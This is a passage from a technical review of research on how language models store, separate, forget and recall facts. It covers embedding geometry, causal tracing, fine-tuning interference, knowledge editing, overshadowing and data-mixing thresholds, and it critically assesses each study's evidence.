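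Wen and colleagues' test with biographies is closer to factual recall. The prompt gave about 100 minor facts about a historical figure, such as the name of Hitler's dog, written as that person's answers to questions. From 2 trillion tokens onward, the model named Hitler about 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of Hitler's doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. The doctor's name probably stayed in the weights throughout, while the model's tendency to connect it with the person in the prompt came and went. The study did not separately measure whether the fact was stored.

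### Two ways to store the same links

A model can give every question its own answer with very different arrangements of its embeddings. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, contrast two of them. In associative memory, the embeddings are arbitrary and a separate weight matrix holds the links between them. In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves hold the links. In the simplest case, the score for $v$ as the answer to $u$ is

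$$f(u,v) = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the embedding of $u$.

Suppose a railway line connects four towns in the order A, B, C, D, and a network has to memorize which towns are neighbours. A table with 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs (the adjacency matrix) is a weighted sum of four patterns, its eigenvectors, with weights of 1.62, 0.62, −0.62 and −1.62. Dot products between embeddings can reproduce only the patterns with positive weights. Keeping just those two gives these scores:

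| Pair of towns | Full table | Two positive patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours (A–B, B–C, C–D) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two stops apart (A–C, B–D) | 0 | 0.22 |
| Three stops apart (A–D) | 0 | 0.00 |

The embeddings now encode something that no single training example contained, namely that A is closer to C than to D. But the margin between neighbours and other pairs has fallen from 1 to 0.28. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accordingly describe retrieval from associative memory as "precise" and retrieval from geometric memory as "approximate". (Each town also gets a high score with itself, 0.67 for B, which a network has to suppress by other means.)

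Approximate scores can still give the right answers, because every neighbour in the table outscores every other town. A network with more layers can also use the negative patterns, which bring the scores back to exactly 1 and 0, while the positive patterns still show which towns are close. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found signs of such negative patterns in their deeper networks, and they suspect transformers mix the two kinds of memory.

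### Evidence from the path-star task

The main experiment used a much larger network of links, shaped like a star with many long arms. The model memorized which points were directly connected. It also trained on finding the path from the centre to the tip of only some of the arms. For the remaining arms, it had to name the first point on the path to a given tip.

Transformers succeeded on arms of six to ten steps, in stars with up to 50,000 points, and reached 100% accuracy in some cases. This is hard to explain with an associative memory, because the model would have to look up the tip's neighbour, then that point's neighbour, and so on back to the centre. Learning to chain that many lookups, with feedback only on the final result, should take exponentially longer as the arm gets longer. But the tip and the first point of an arm had more similar embeddings than points on different arms,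 even though the two had never appeared together for the arms in the test. The model could therefore compare the first points of all the arms and pick the one whose embedding best matched the tip's. Models with frozen embeddings failed at the task.

The obvious explanations for this arrangement don't work well. The model didn't need path-finding exercises to organise its embeddings this way, because the arrangement also appeared in models that had memorized only the direct links. A shortage of space didn't rule out a lookup table on small graphs, because the same networks could memorize all the links with frozen embeddings. The geometry also appeared without the usual penalties on large weights, and it isn't much more compact than a lookup table, which needs at most about twice as much information for a star-shaped graph.

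On small graphs, wide networks also took longer to learn the geometry, forming it in about 100 steps of gradient descent but finding a lookup table in two. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the arrangement to a bias toward the patterns with the largest positive weights. These patterns also dominate the connections over many steps, because following links $\ell$ times raises each weight to the power $\ell$. The bias appeared in a two-layer network without any limit on space, but the researchers don't know why it prevails in deeper networks that could use a lookup table instead.

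Here the separate links came first and the clustering later, whereas in the biographies the model started with what the answers had in common. One likely reason is that the points of the star share no tokens. Two questions about birthplaces share most of their words, and a model can use that overlap immediately. But it can discover that two points lie on the same arm only by combining many links. Pretraining may therefore separate some facts over time while drawing others together.

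This is the best experimental support for the idea that training clusters facts even when the task doesn't require it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that the clustering may limit accurate retrieval and lead models to invent links. They also consider the lookup picture sufficient for unrelated facts. Their models were small and learned symbols instead of sentences, so it is unclear how far a large language model arranges its knowledge this way.

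### Close in one layer and distinct in another

The star's geometry appeared in the token embeddings, the vectors a transformer starts from. Later layers can still separate facts whose embeddings are close, as they must to give different capitals for France and Spain. They can also bring together representations that start far apart, such as those of "The capital of France is" and "The Louvre is in the city of", which lead to the same answer.

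Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, studied the last hidden layer. They repeated a pair of tokens in a prompt until the model reliably predicted the second token from the first, then compared the two tokens' internal states with those at the pair's first appearance. Some neuroscientists expect learning to push moderately similar memories apart, but to leave very similar and very different ones unchanged or draw them together.

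Results from six models roughly fitted this expectation. Pairs with an initial cosine similarity of up to about 0.5 moved closer together. Pairs between 0.55 and 0.75 moved apart, but only after accuracy had levelled off, and pairs above 0.75 changed little on average. Pairs moved further apart when the second token had many close competitors in the rest of the vocabulary. This also happened to very similar pairs, so their small average change was the result of movements in both directions.

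All this learning took place in the prompt, with the weights unchanged, so it is not evidence about how pretraining stores facts. The two tokens were also the cue and answer of a single association, like France and Paris, rather than two facts a model might confuse, like the capitals of France and Spain. In the last layer, a token's state largely reflects the model's prediction of the next token. Because each token follows the other in a repeating pair, part of the change may reflect new predictions rather than a reorganised memory.

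### Where the lookup happens

Between the embeddings and the output, a model has to find the information that belongs to a particular subject. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) uses Michael Jordan as an idealised example. Attention brings information about the first name to the "Jordan" token. The MLP layers then combine the two names into a feature for this person, and that feature retrieves facts about him, such as that he plays basketball.

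The combining step is a form of pattern separation. If a model added orthogonal vectors for each first and last name, Michael Jordan and Michael Jackson would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A unit that activates only when both "Michael" and "Jordan" are present does not respond to Michael Jackson, so the facts attached to it stay separate from Jackson's.

Researchers often use causal tracing to find where this happens in real models. They add noise to the subject's embedding until the model loses the answer, then restore the original activity of one component at a time and measure how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied this method to several model families. Early MLP layers had the largest effect in GPT and LLaMA models, as earlier studies had found, but early attention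 layers had the largest effect in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen.

The difference between model families is fairly uncertain. The main comparison used 100 facts and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A second test, which put corrupted activity back into the attention layers, had little effect on the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues concluded that this test was too weak, and a third one, which set the layers' outputs to zero, again suggested a larger role for attention. Even if the difference is real, the early attention layers may not store the facts. Restoring their activity could bring back the answer by giving later MLP layers a clean version of the name.

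*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this plausible. It traced recall in a model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Restoring the first attention layer at the subject's tokens had an effect of 0.24, restoring the next eight MLP layers had an effect of 0.78, and restoring both had an effect of 0.94. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, so the MLP layers seem to do the lookup together, using what attention has written at the subject's position.

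In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) also found that recall takes several layers. They studied 2,000 facts that LLaMA 3.1 8B recalled correctly and 2,000 that Qwen3 8B did. They froze the subject's state from a given layer onward and checked whether the model still gave the right answer. On average, the state needed no more processing after about layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen.

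They then looked for the smallest set of layers the model needed for each answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let some layers process Merkel's state and gave the others the corresponding state for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need Merkel's state in the replaced layers. The smallest set averaged about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding as a layer, and the layers were often not consecutive. For about 80% of the facts, a different and usually deeper set also worked. Hochman and colleagues therefore call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". Their findings are compatible with the earlier evidence for storage in MLPs, which Garcia and colleagues consider strong, if each fact is spread over several MLP layers.

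A fact may not become separate from others at a single layer. In LLaMA, inserting only the finished state for Merkel into the later layers, while keeping Gates in all the earlier ones, gave the right answer for about 56% of facts. For the rest, the model also needed information from the subject's earlier states. It is also unclear whether the alternative paths are used in normal recall, since they appeared only when the researchers intervened.

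The experiment doesn't show how well the layers separate similar subjects. The replacement subject had to be the same type as the original and have a different answer, but it didn't have to be otherwise similar. Replacing Merkel with another German politician, and asking for a detail that differs between them, would be a harder test.

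## When learning or changing one fact damages similar ones

If a model stored each fact separately, teaching it a new one would not affect the others. Researchers can test this by training a pretrained model a little further and then asking it old questions again. Worse answers show that facts overlap, but not that pretraining failed to separate them, because the model could answer the old questions before the extra training. The test doesn't show whether similar facts also damage each other during pretraining, and there is less evidence about that.

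### New facts with familiar-looking names

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 16,000 questions, half of which it could already answer. They tested it on questions outside the training set that it could answer before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these reached 93% as the model got used to the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they left the new facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so learning new facts caused the damage, not fine-tuning itself.

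They then taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both cases, from 1,000 facts up to a million. Accuracy on real places fell 39 percentage points from its peak with a million realistic names, but 0 to 4 points with random identifiers, however many there were.

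A simple capacity limit would not produce this difference. If new facts pushed out old ones because the model was full, a million identifiers should do about as much harm as a million names, since the model has to store a country for each. The model probably had enough space anyway. Storing one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million facts need about 7.6 million bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, a model of this size can hold 3 billion bits, though pretraining will have used some of that.

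The result also counts against the idea that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts mainly teaches a model to answer when it doesn't know. The model was trained on the same number of unfamiliar facts with both kinds of label.

Kaplan and colleagues varied the overlap more gradually by replacing one or two pieces of each name with pieces of identifiers. They used the original model's last layer to measure how similar the labels were to real cities, then taught the model 10,000 facts of each kind.

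| Label | Mean cosine similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The type of answer made little difference. With a million facts, scores fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like labels and by about 4 points with identifiers, whether the answers were real countries, invented countries or random labels.

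This is the best evidence so far that similar facts interfere inside a language model's weights. Its weakness is that pieces of a place name often hint at the country, and training on a million name-like labels with random countries teaches the model to ignore such hints. That could lower accuracy on real places even if the model lost nothing it had stored about each one.

### How overlap turns into forgetting

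Kaplan and colleagues explain their results with the same kind of memory matrix that Nichani and colleagues use. A small training step on a new fact $j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old fact $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\big[u_y\cdot(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\big]\,(k_j\cdot k_h)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $u_y$ is the output vector for answer $y$, and $u_{a_j}$ is the one for the new fact's answer. $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The square bracket determines which answers gain. The overlap between the two keys determines how much of that gain reaches the old fact. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece in proportion to how much the two keys overlap.

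Over many new facts, these pushes partly cancel. The typical size of the combined push grows with $\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old fact's key and each new fact's key. The model forgets the old fact when the combined push exceeds that fact's margin. This fits another of their findings, that accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts the model had known less reliably, compared with 13 on well-known ones.

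However, the cosines in the table can't be the overlaps in this formula. With a mean cosine of 0.45, a million identifiers would have an $S$ of at least 200,000, while $S$ can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 name-like labels. The identifiers should then have done more damage, but the drop was about 4 points for the identifiers and about 10 for the names. Perhaps much of the 0.45 comes from a direction that nearly all of the model's internal states share and that doesn't need to affect fact lookup. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative and use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

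### Holding a model to its earlier predictions

Their remedy is self-distillation. They train the model briefly on questions it can already answer, save a frozen copy, and then teach it the new facts with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}})$$

The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the copy's. It applies only to the training questions, so the method needs none of the original pretraining text. In the experiment with 16,000 questions, self-distillation reduced the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed a similar benefit.

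Methods that restricted changes to the weights had a final accuracy of 78–84% on the old facts, compared with 91% for self-distillation. A weight penalty limits every change equally, including changes that would not affect any similar fact. Self-distillation's penalty on probabilities mostly restrains the answers that compete with each other. Applying it to only the copy's 76 most likely tokens worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection.

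A developer who doesn't want the model to learn new facts can update only its attention layers. This kept accuracy on old facts at 93%, and the model learned 1% of the new ones.

The model can learn the new facts without losing the old ones, so the interference is avoidable even though both are stored in the same weights. Ordinary next-token training on the new facts doesn't prevent it.

### Distinct facts can move together

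A model may still hold a fact that it no longer produces. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which fine-tuning on new facts made a model stop producing old ones. The model then recovered some of the old facts without being shown them again.

Their minimal model is a two-layer network that stores facts with the keys

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

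where $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is random, and $\alpha$ is roughly the cosine similarity between any two keys. The possible answers form two halves. The network first learned facts with answers from both halves, then new facts with answers only from the second. Early in this later training, the internal state $h_a$ of each old fact changes at the rate

$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

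where $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on the particular old fact, so all the old states move by nearly the same amount in the same direction. The differences between them hardly change, but every old question now favours answers from the second half.

Suppose a model gives Paris 5 points and Madrid 2 as the capital of France, the reverse for Spain, and Quito 1 point for both. Learning many facts whose answers are South American capitals might then add 6 points to Quito for every country. The model would now answer Quito to both questions, but Paris would still beat Madrid by 3 points for France and lose by 3 for Spain. Subtracting the 6 points from Quito would make both answers right again.

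In the minimal model, accuracy on old facts with answers in the first half fell to 0.17, but for 93% of these facts the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in that half. Removing the part of the change shared across facts raised accuracy from 0.17 to 1.00. After about 1,000 training steps, the same correction raised it only from 0.55 to 0.91, because smaller changes specific to each fact had built up.

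The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales every state to the same length. Without it, the old answers never returned. As the shared part grows, rescaling shrinks the part that identifies each fact. This helps while the network is still wrong about the new facts. Once it has learned them, the shared part becomes a hindrance, so training reduces it and many old answers return.

Small transformers trained on invented biographies behaved similarly. In one without MLP layers, accuracy on old facts fell to 12%, and subtracting the average change in scores restored nearly all of them. With MLP layers, the same correction raised accuracy from 53% to 99%. When the new answers came from both halves, accuracy declined slowly instead of collapsing suddenly.

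### The same correction in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled before fine-tuning. In separate runs, they taught it either random details about invented people or the manufacturers of real products. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to any of the 422 facts.

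A real model's old facts appear in many kinds of prompt, so there is no single set of states to average. Palit and colleagues instead subtracted the largest single component of the change in each weight matrix. This component made up about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. Subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect on old facts.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled | After the subtraction | New facts recalled | After the subtraction |
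|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The recovery is large but less complete than in the minimal model, and the model loses many of its new facts. To test whether the subtraction simply undoes some of the training, Palit and colleagues compared corrected and ordinary models that recalled equally many new facts. When both recalled 34% of the manufacturers, the corrected model recalled 88% of the old facts and the ordinary one 73%. When both recalled 66%, the figures were 79% and 72%.

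With invented people, the model recovered some of the old facts during further training, but with real products its recall of them kept declining. A product's type is a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the shared change keeps helping the model predict the new answers, and training doesn't push the model to reverse it. Palit and colleagues suggest that whatever helps a model generalise to new facts may also prevent it from recovering old ones. That would be a conflict between generalisation and recall, though it concerns access to old facts during later training. The two kinds of new fact also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

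Kaplan and colleagues seem to have measured a different kind of damage, because the old facts in their experiments probably did not just move together. They mixed questions that the model could already answer into its training, which should limit a shared shift. In the minimal model, repeating 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 0.17 to 0.50, but raised their final accuracy only from 0.54 to 0.62. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the old facts' internal states moved relative to one another, and did so much less with self-distillation.

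### Editing a stored fact

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer to a particular question, usually without ordinary retraining. It aims to change the answer however the question is worded, while leaving everything else the same.

The earlier least-squares store of three people's workplaces, whose keys have a cosine of 0.8, shows why this is hard. Suppose the third person moves from Paris to Oslo, and an editor corrects the matrix along that person's key. Oslo's score for the first person, who works in Lyon, rises from 0 to 0.8, and Lyon's margin falls from 1 to 0.2. A second edit like this could make the answer wrong. The original store had separated the facts perfectly well, so side effects like these don't prove that a store failed to separate its facts.

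An edit could instead use the vector $q_3$ from that example, which leaves the other facts unchanged. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) applies this principle by limiting edits to directions that the facts it aims to preserve do not use. These directions become scarce as more facts are stored, and none are left once there are as many independent keys as dimensions.

Garcia and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the whole MLP layer with one that stores the revised set of facts. They compared this with AlphaEdit and other methods on an artificial task about books and their authors. The score combined whether the edited facts changed, whether the changes held in other wordings, and whether the remaining facts stayed correct. With 10% of the facts edited, replacing the layer scored 0.999, while AlphaEdit, the best of the other methods, scored 0.550. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error,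 rose by only 2% on the other text.

In a second version of the task, the original layer came from a formula instead of training. The best competing method reached 0.847 in this version, while swapping stayed above 0.98. So the size of swapping's advantage depends a good deal on how the original layer stores its facts. AlphaEdit's score of 0.550 combines three things, so it doesn't separately measure the damage to unedited facts.

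The setting made swapping easier. The transformer had a single layer and learned to use a fact-storing MLP that Garcia and colleagues had built separately and frozen. They also had a complete list of the facts, so they could build a replacement containing both the edited and unedited ones. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, and Hochman and colleagues found that recall in these models usually involves several layers. The result shows that one can replace a small network's store of facts without disturbing how the rest of the network uses it, but it doesn't provide a way to edit ChatGPT.

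### When a common fact displaces a rarer one

Models can also confuse similar facts without any later training. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. "North Korea" determines the answer, and "singer" has too little influence. This error, which they call knowledge overshadowing, can occur even if every statement in the training text is true.

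They trained models from scratch on artificial statements in two groups. The statements shared most of their tokens, but a few distinguishing tokens determined which of two answers was right, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". One group was more common. They measured overshadowing by

$$R = \frac{p(\text{common answer}\mid\text{rare prompt})}{p(\text{common answer}\mid\text{common prompt})}$$

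$R$ is 1 if the model ignores the distinguishing tokens and 0 if it never gives the common answer to a rare prompt.

As the common group went from 2 to 100 times the size of the rare one, $R$ rose in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio. The model has much less to gain overall from learning the difference at high ratios, which helps explain the rise. By the formula for merging two facts, ignoring the difference adds an average of 0.64 nats per statement to the loss at a ratio of 2 to 1, but only 0.056 at 100 to 1.

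The effect of shared wording is more relevant to the clustering view. With relative frequency fixed, $R$ also rose as the shared part of the prompt became longer relative to the distinguishing part, so mistakes became more common as prompts became more alike. However, attention may have picked out the few distinguishing tokens less reliably when there were more shared ones, in which case the mistakes would not have come from overlap between stored facts.

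Zhang and colleagues also found more overshadowing in larger models, which they attribute to stronger compression. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) tracked overshadowing during training and found that it rose to nearly 100% early on, then receded. Larger models tended to start overshadowing sooner and recover from it sooner, so a larger model can look better or worse than a smaller one depending on when researchers test it. This rise and fall resembles what Zucchet and colleagues saw with biographies, where the model learned typical answers well before individual ones.

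Some overshadowed facts are still stored in the model's weights. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a test that deletes part of a prompt and checks whether the model's probabilities change. If they barely change, the deleted part had too little influence. Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison to amplify the neglected part while the model writes its answer. This improved results on their overshadowing test by 27.9% without further training, so the model must have already stored at least some of the facts it had been getting wrong.

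### Facts lost during pretraining

Pretraining is itself a long sequence of updates, so a model can lose facts during pretraining as well as afterward. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model gained and lost over intervals of 20,000 training steps. The model lost 5.2% of facts even when their subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000 passages during an interval. It also learned 8% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together only one to ten times. Frequency therefore does not fully determine what a model can recall at a given moment. These figures don't show whether similar facts caused the losses, or whether the lost facts came back.

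Barman and colleagues found the correlation between similar Wikipedia sentences and wrong answers in Qwen2.5-7B, a model that had already been trained. Their questions came from PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about people, places and works. They counted a sentence as similar if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the question's was above 0.4.

| Similar sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
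| Under 50 | 1.000 |
| 50–200 | 0.257 |
| 200–500 | 0.170 |
| Over 1,000 | 0.113 |

The paper doesn't give a numerical accuracy for another group, which had 500 to 1,000 similar sentences. It also doesn't give the number of questions in each group, which matters most for the first group, where accuracy was 1.000. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get 50 in a row right only 0.5% of the time, so a perfect score suggests that the group was very small or its questions were very easy. Without that group, accuracy falls from 0.257 to 0.113, a much smaller drop than from 1.000.

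The measure of similarity is also doubtful. A cosine of 0.4 is a low threshold for this embedding model. In their word-list experiment, Barman and colleagues used 0.864, the threshold at which the same model produced no matches with unrelated words. The sentences came from a sample of 20,000, not from Qwen's training data, so a question with over 1,000 "neighbours" was similar to more than one in 20 of them. The count may mostly reflect the type of question. For example, Wikipedia has many sentences about where people were born, and questions about birthplaces may be harder than questions about capitals for other reasons.

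Barman and colleagues do not report controlling for the type of question or the popularity of its subject. Popularity could bias the result either way. Famous subjects have more sentences about them, but articles on obscure villages and minor athletes closely resemble thousands of others. PopQA includes Wikipedia page views for every subject, so comparing equally popular subjects within each type of question would show whether the decline remains.

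## Do facts and general skill compete for the same weights?

A model has a limited number of weights. Even if it stores similar facts without confusing them, the weights it uses for them might otherwise have helped it reason, do arithmetic or follow a text. Memorizing could also harm these skills indirectly, because a model with enough weights to memorize its training examples may never learn the rule behind them.

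### Sums and capitals in very small models

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, looked for this trade-off in transformers that read and write one character at a time. One dataset contained the 200 additions and subtractions of two single digits, except 5+7, 7+5, 5−7 and 7−5. The other contained 50 sentences of the form "Capital of X is Y". They trained models of four sizes on each dataset separately, then on both together, and tested each model ten times on the four missing problems.

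| Parameters | Missing sums right, trained on sums only | Capitals recalled, trained on capitals only | Missing sums right, trained on both | Capitals recalled, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8% | 0 of 40 | 2% |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 88% |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

(The sizes are for the models trained on sums. The others were slightly larger.)

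After training on sums alone, the three larger models scored 98% on the whole set of 200, which means they got every sum they had seen and none of those left out of training. Barron and White conclude that a small model learns the rule because it lacks the space to memorize the sums, while a larger one just memorizes them. They also think that having to memorize facts prevents a model from learning rules.

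The joint training is weak evidence for that last claim. The three larger models had already failed on the missing sums without any capitals to learn, so adding the capitals did not make them worse there. Only the smallest model got worse, and it also fell to 31% on additions and 39% on subtractions. Nearly all of those problems were in its training data, so it seems to have been too small for the combined task.

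There are also reasons to doubt the main result. It rests on four sums, all involving the same two digits. When the numbers went up to 19, the smallest model got none of the additions and under 5% of the subtractions right, so Barron and White call what it learned "narrow extrapolation". They report each model's best score at any point in training, on an evaluation that included the missing sums. The largest model trained at a learning rate a thousand times lower than the others'. Training it for 1.5 million steps didn't help, but they lowered the learning rate further for that run.

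Even if the result is right, it may not carry over to large models. A model can easily memorize 196 sums, but no model can memorize the sums of all of the roughly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so a large model trained on varied arithmetic still has to find some kind of rule. Farné and colleagues also found that spare capacity can help, because it lets one network both learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it.

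### When a fact is too rare to be worth storing

Any particular set of facts makes up a small share of pretraining text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text to study the effect of that share.

Models with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies until these made up about 30% of the training text. Models with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero accuracy at 30% and reached 80% at 40%. Gu and colleagues saw the same kind of jump when they kept the biographies' share of the text fixed and made the model larger.

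Training for longer barely helped. A 70-million-parameter model trained on text that was 20% biographies still recalled almost none of them after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which were trained only on biographies, needed just 1,000 exposures to fill their capacity.

A simple lack of space doesn't explain this. At about 48 bits per person, 1.28 million biographies contain roughly 61 million bits, while a model with 410 million parameters can hold about 820 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

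Gu and colleagues suggest that the model uses its capacity for whatever lowers the loss most. Suppose that a model with $M$ bits of capacity for web text has a loss on that text of $C + AM^{-\alpha}$, where $A$, $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. One more bit then lowers the loss by $\alpha A M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Spending that bit on a fact lowers the loss in proportion to $f$, the frequency of the fact in the training mixture. If biographies make up a share $r$ of the mixture, the fact is worth storing only when

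$$f > (1-r)\,\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The jump was sudden because all the biographies were equally common, so they became worth storing at about the same point. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so using another bit of capacity on those patterns helps less, and storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile.

To test this, they trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at different frequencies. The theory predicted that the threshold would fall as $M^{-1.28}$, and it fell as $M^{-1.15}$. At that rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They found a similar pattern in Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Larger models reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects than smaller models did, though the rate of improvement differed between families.

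Gu and colleagues' theory assumes a learner that makes the best possible use of its capacity, and real training may fall short of that. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from each exposure fades, which would also produce a threshold, even without competition for capacity. But the theory predicts roughly correctly how the threshold changes with model size, and fading alone does not.

Their thresholds can apply to skills too. When they mixed in examples of calculating the slope between two points, models learned to do this only above a certain model size or share of the data. So the competition is between common and rare material, and common text can keep a model from learning a rare skill just as it can a rare fact.

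Removing some of the facts from the training data can therefore help a model recall more of them. When trained on the full set of 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half and repeated each biography more often, it recalled 37% of the full set. Keeping 56% raised this to 40%, but when they kept 62.5%, the model again recalled almost none.

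Shorter wording also helped the model learn facts. In an experiment with real Wikipedia biographies, researchers added lines giving just a name, a birth date and an occupation, while keeping the total share of biographical text at 10%. When these lines came to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. General ability stayed within the researchers' limit, which allowed a drop of about 2% on other tests.

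Raising the share of biographies to 30% slightly exceeded that limit. But the model still recalled almost none of them, so storing them can't have caused the decline. A more likely cause is that the model had less web text to learn from.

### Removing weights that few texts rely on

Researchers can also remove part of a trained model's weights and see which abilities suffer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, choosing what to remove by measuring loss curvature.

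A direction is a pattern of changes to a model's weights. The loss on a text is sharply curved in a direction if a small change to the weights in that direction raises the loss steeply, and flat if the loss hardly moves. A passage that the model has memorized word for word usually has some very sharp directions, because a slight change to the weights is enough to cause errors when the model recites it.

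But these directions differ from passage to passage. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and zero for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 5 for all 1,000. Their average curvatures are 0.1 and 5. Averaging over many texts therefore makes the directions behind individual memories look flat, while those behind widely shared abilities stay curved.

Computing every curvature in a large model is impractical, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

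$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{T}, \qquad \text{curvature of piece } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i\mu_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are the main patterns in the layer's inputs, and $\mu_j$ is the strength of each. The vectors $u_i$ are the main patterns in the error signals that come back to the layer's outputs, and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of each. $C_{ij}$ is the amount of the piece pairing $u_i$ with $v_j$ in the matrix.

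In three late layers of OLMo 2 7B, the team edited two of the three matrices in each MLP. They kept the most curved pieces of these matrices, enough to account for 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The effect depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
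| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy on common factual relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, but accuracy on one of the rarest, a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. This roughly fits the idea that rare facts depend on weights that little else uses. The difference is also partly a result of the method, which deletes whatever matters to few of the texts in the sample.

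Arithmetic doesn't fit a simple division between facts and skills. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized many individual sums, or it may have a precise method for arithmetic that isn't needed to predict most text. Merullo and colleagues say they can't tell which from their results.

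Reasoning survived the edit, so it must rely at least partly on different parts of the weights from fact recall. The two can coexist in one matrix, but they could still compete for space during training. Deleting facts after training doesn't show what the model would have learned if that space had been free from the start.

The same edit did improve an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues had trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Removing the flattest pieces from two layers erased nearly all the memorized random labels and raised accuracy on new pictures from 67.0% to 71.7%. But most of those labels were wrong, so memorizing them was more likely to harm the classifier than memorizing true facts, such as capitals, is to harm a language model. In the language model OLMo 2, the edit worsened predictions of ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

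### A lookup table for short phrases

A more direct test is to train a model from the start with a separate store for facts. If facts take up capacity that reasoning could use, this model should reason better than an ordinary one of the same size. Complementary learning systems theory offers another reason to try this, since it proposes that the brain has two stores.

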